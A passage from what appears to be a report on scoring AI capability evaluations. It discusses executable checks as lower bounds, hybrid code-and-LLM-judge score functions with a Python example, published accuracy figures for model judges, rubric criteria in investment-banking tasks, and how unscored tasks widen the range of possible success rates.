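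Defenders of executable checks can reply that if the check is sound and the subject did not exploit it, a pass still shows that the subject can do that task, regardless of how it performs elsewhere. The tasks a subject has passed therefore give a lower bound on what it can do. In a dangerous domain, a lower bound may be enough for an evaluator to act on. For example, one working exploit against a well-defended system is a reason for stronger safeguards even if the subject writes poor reports.

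Passing executable checks sets a lower bound on the tasks a model can do. This can show that a model is dangerous, but failing or skipping the tasks cannot show that it is safe. The bound also doesn't extend from tasks to whole jobs. METR's maintainers judged about half of the passing patches they reviewed not good enough to merge, so passing the tests does not show that a model can do a maintainer's job.

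### Scores that combine code and a judge

Many tasks have some requirements that code can decide and others that need judgment. A score function can apply code to the first group before it calls a judge about the second. ACD's short-story task, for example, could become:

```python
def score(t, submission):
    if len(submission.split()) < 200:
        return 0.0
    ok = eval_with_llm_judge(
        instructions(t), submission,
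        ["The story has a clear beginning, middle and end."])
    return 1.0 if ok else 0.0
```

A 150-word story now fails for being too short, regardless of the judge's verdict. The judge still evaluates everything else, so the function should ideally store both verdicts. If it stores only the final 0 or 1, nobody can later tell whether a story failed for its length or its construction, or replace the judge's verdict with a better judge's.

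The usefulness of such a score depends on how reliably a judge can decide one narrow requirement at a time. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, using 2,458 rubric items that people had labelled as satisfied or unsatisfied. A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of satisfied items that the judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied items that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

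On research reports, the best of 18 model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%. On records of coding agents at work, which were about seven times as long, the best was GPT-5.4 at 89.4%. Human annotators scored about 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were roughly as accurate as a single careful person. Judges did better on some kinds of item than on others. On the reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format but 86.4% on logic. A program could check many of the format items instead of a model.

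These figures cover requirements that people had already made clear. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or unverifiable, including those that depended on personal taste. A rubric newly written by a scientist model would contain such items, which have no correct verdict.

A judge's small error rate also compounds when a pass requires every item in a rubric. If a judge accepts each satisfied item 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a flawless submission passes a 20-item rubric only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. At 90% per item, it passes 12% of the time. When a capability record needs a single yes or no, the judge should therefore check only essential items, and as few of them as possible.

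Work in finance shows how many rubric items code might check instead of a model judge. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, collected 2,464 criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks that each ask for spreadsheets, slides or other documents. They sorted the criteria by how someone would check them. Recomputing a figure accounts for 21.2% of the criteria, and confirming a number against its source accounts for 16.2%. Adding checks on required sections, labels, dates and links between files brings the total to about 74%. Another 16.5% concern visual style, and only 5.2% concern disclosures and the written argument.

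In principle, then, a program could decide most of the criteria, but the values it needs to check aren't always in the same place. One agent may put the purchase price in cell B4 of the first sheet, and another may put it on a separate sheet under a different label. Dücker and colleagues therefore use an agent, called Gandalf, as the judge. Gandalf opens the files, runs calculations of its own choice and decides whether each criterion is met. It works on a copy so that it cannot alter what it is grading.

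On a test its developers built, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash detected unmet criteria with an F1 score of 0.864, slightly ahead of the best existing tool's 0.852, at a fifth of the cost. Its calculations are exact, but the verdict still depends on a model's judgment because a model chooses the calculations and interprets the results. A scientist could avoid this by telling the subject which cell to use for each figure. The check would then be executable, as Scale AI recommends wherever code can determine the result, but organising the spreadsheet would no longer be part of the task.

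A benchmark still relies on a model judge if its code only adds up the judge's opinions. *TruthInsightBench* has a model decide whether a scientific claim fully, partly or not at all satisfies each of 29 items, and code then calculates a weighted total. The arithmetic is exactly repeatable, but all of the roughly 21,000 decisions came from one compressed version of a single model, GLM-5.1, and the project left checking that judge's consistency to later work. The four agents tested, all based on the same small model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They did well at documenting their evidence but earned only 11% to 16% of the points for testing alternative explanations. That gap is large enough to be believable, though a different judge might have scored both skills higher or lower.

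Every record should also state how many proposed tasks it could not score. Suppose a scientist proposes 1,000 tasks, programs can score 600 of them, and the subject passes 480. The reported success rate is 80%. If the subject would have failed all 400 unscored tasks, its success rate on everything proposed would be 48%, and if it would have passed them all, 88%. In general, for *N* proposed tasks with *s* passes and *u* unscored tasks, the rate lies between

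*s*/*N* and (*s* + *u*)/*N*.

These limits assume that the checkers made no mistakes, so any checker errors would widen the range further. The unscored share should be reported for each domain, since a low overall figure can hide a domain, such as manipulation, where almost no tasks were scored. It also helps to separate tasks that only a judge could score from those whose checker failed its own tests, because a better checker might be able to score the second kind.

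If programs had scored only the 292 families in the most checkable clusters of ACD's main run, and their results had matched ACD's own verdicts, GPT-4o would have passed 225. Its success rate on all 1,330 families could have been anywhere from 17% to 95%, depending on how it did on the 1,038 left unscored.
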